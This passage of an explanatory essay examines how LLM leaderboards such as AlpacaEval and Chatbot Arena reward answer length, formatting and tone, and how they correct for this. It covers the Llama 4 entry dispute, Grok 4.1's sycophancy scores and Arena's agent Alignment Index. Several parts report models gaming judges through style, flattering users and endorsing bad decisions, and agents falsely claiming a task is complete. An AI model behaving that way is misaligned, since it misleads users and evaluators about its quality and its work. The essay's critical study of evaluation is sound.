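The medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained had a similar advantage. It won when judges used the rubric it was trained on and lost when they didn't.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

Public leaderboards can give high scores to the same traits as a reward, even when the developer has no control over the test. AlpacaEval has a model answer 805 instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. Its designers randomized the order of the two answers but did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers, because people showed a similar preference. The lack of a length correction became a serious weakness once developers began competing on the leaderboard.

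Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how easily a model could raise its win rate by writing longer answers. They told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the win rates before and after correcting for length.

| Win rate before and after correction | Concise answers | Standard answers | Detailed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
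| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9%, then 41.9% | 50.0%, then 50.0% | 64.3%, then 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4%, then 21.6% | 15.8%, then 30.2% | 23.2%, then 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2%, then 18.2% | 15.7%, then 25.3% | 24.4%, then 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7%, then 23.0% | 18.3%, then 23.7% | 24.6%, then 23.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its standard answers have a 50% win rate. Asking it for more detail raised its original win rate to 64.3%.

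The correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits the judge's decisions with a regression:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(\text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{length})}\right) + \text{instruction}\right)$$

The model term measures how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much the judge favors length for that model. The tanh function levels off, so each increase in length has less effect than the last. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

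Suppose the model and instruction terms add up to −0.4, $\phi$ is 1, and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.76, so the answer has a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 40%.

A developer could also exploit this method by deliberately cutting answers short wherever its model does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues discourage this by limiting the size of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length.

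After the correction, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. Open models trained with human feedback lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the judge's preference for length. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests the judge had favored length more than people do, though with only 38 models the improvement is just short of statistical significance.

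A judge that agrees with people's votes doesn't necessarily measure quality, and a corrected judge may still favor other features. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

### Chatbot Arena's style correction

Human voters reward style too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group that then ran Chatbot Arena separated this effect from the rest of a model's score. The site normally estimates a strength $\beta$ for each model from users' votes, and the difference between two strengths predicts which model will win. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

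$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right)$$

The features $z_k$ measure length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each is the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of the two values, then normalized. A 20-token difference therefore counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02 before normalizing) but for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients $\gamma_k$ together, so a model gets less credit for wins that its style would predict.

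Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalized difference is in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore due to the length of the answers that contained them.

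| Model | Original rank | Corrected for length | Corrected for length and formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |

Length may be a sign of quality as well as a way to win votes. If a model writes longer answers because it explains its reasoning, style control may remove some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledges this and planned randomized trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

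The first version of style control also left out tone. Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, used a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered the ranks of Grok 3 and of a special version of Meta's Llama 4.

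### Meta's Llama 4 entry

That version had already caused a dispute. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement said that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the leaderboard, by then called LMArena, which put Maverick in second place. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took this to be the released model, then added a correction. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that several testers had noticed large differences between the model's performance on LMArena and elsewhere.

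LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 comparisons with their prompts, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals', and they often used emojis. With style control, the model fell from second place to fifth. The version Meta had released entered the leaderboard soon afterward and ranked 32nd.

The gap between fifth and 32nd shows that the experimental version's rank was a poor guide to the released model, even after correcting for length and formatting. Tone and emojis may account for some of the difference, and the two models may have differed in substance. But the ranks exaggerate the difference because many models had nearly equal scores.

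Voters had read these same answers and preferred them. A cheerful answer with emojis may look better than a plain one beside it. People can see that a model always writes this way only by reading many of its answers, which the published comparisons let them do.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model "to optimize for human preference". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized entries. Meta said it was experimenting with different versions, and its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models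 for different benchmarks.

None of this shows how Meta trained the experimental version. Its style may have come from a reward model, examples or instructions, so the case is better evidence about what wins votes than about reward hacking during training.

### First impressions and averages

A style that wins a vote can become tiresome over weeks of use. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70% of votes are the first a user casts in a session. Birchtree's blog post *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* compares such votes to taste tests in which people take a single sip and tend to choose the sweeter drink. OpenAI's user test covered repeated use, and people were more likely to return to the flattering GPT-4o each day. But returning often is weak evidence that a chatbot is good for someone, since they may be coming back for the flattery.

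Averaging can hide a serious fault even when users dislike it. Suppose users prefer a new model in 54% of comparisons on ordinary prompts, which make up 97% of a test. On the other 3%, where the model endorses bad decisions, they prefer it only 20% of the time. Its overall win rate is still 53%. If some users like having their bad decisions endorsed, the win rate will be higher.

A test for a specific problem can detect what an average misses, but it only helps if the developer acts on the result. In November 2025, xAI gave early builds of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users for two weeks, and they preferred it to the previous model in 64.78% of blind comparisons. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also describes a sycophancy test in which the user adds misleading information to a question. Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It's Very Eager to Please* reports scores of 0.19 with reasoning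 and 0.23 without, where lower is better. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* describes this as a rise. Unlike OpenAI in April, xAI had measured the problem, but it still released the model.

### Leaderboards in 2026

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, uses style control by default on its text leaderboard as of October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also corrects for how long answers take to load.

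Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other changes since the Llama 4 dispute. Since September 2025, if a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the public version. In May 2026, Arena corrected two more biases in votes it had begun collecting during ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. The same regression method corrects these biases, but only after someone has noticed them and found a way to measure them.

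Arena also tests models as agents. Its Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, tracks signs such as whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask the model to try again. One measure scored how well a model fixed its mistakes after a user corrected it, so a model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine could score well, while one that made none received no credit. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge. In October, it added an Alignment Index, which looks for unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that a task is complete.

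A test for known failures still won't catch an unexpected one. OpenAI's goblins became common in 2026 without any evaluation score collapsing.

### When striking samples mislead

People who read model samples can also be wrong about what matters. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a ChatGPT voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and flirted so much during a livestream that the company cut the sound. Outside testers with early access thanked the chatbot more often than usual, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. This suggested that a humanlike voice might make people emotionally dependent.

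OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the result surprised the researchers. Voice mode made no difference, and the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. But the study gave the company a better idea of which users to worry about than the memorable recordings had.

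The study was too small to rule out rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 981 participants resembled users in general, there was about a 50% chance that none of them showed such signs.
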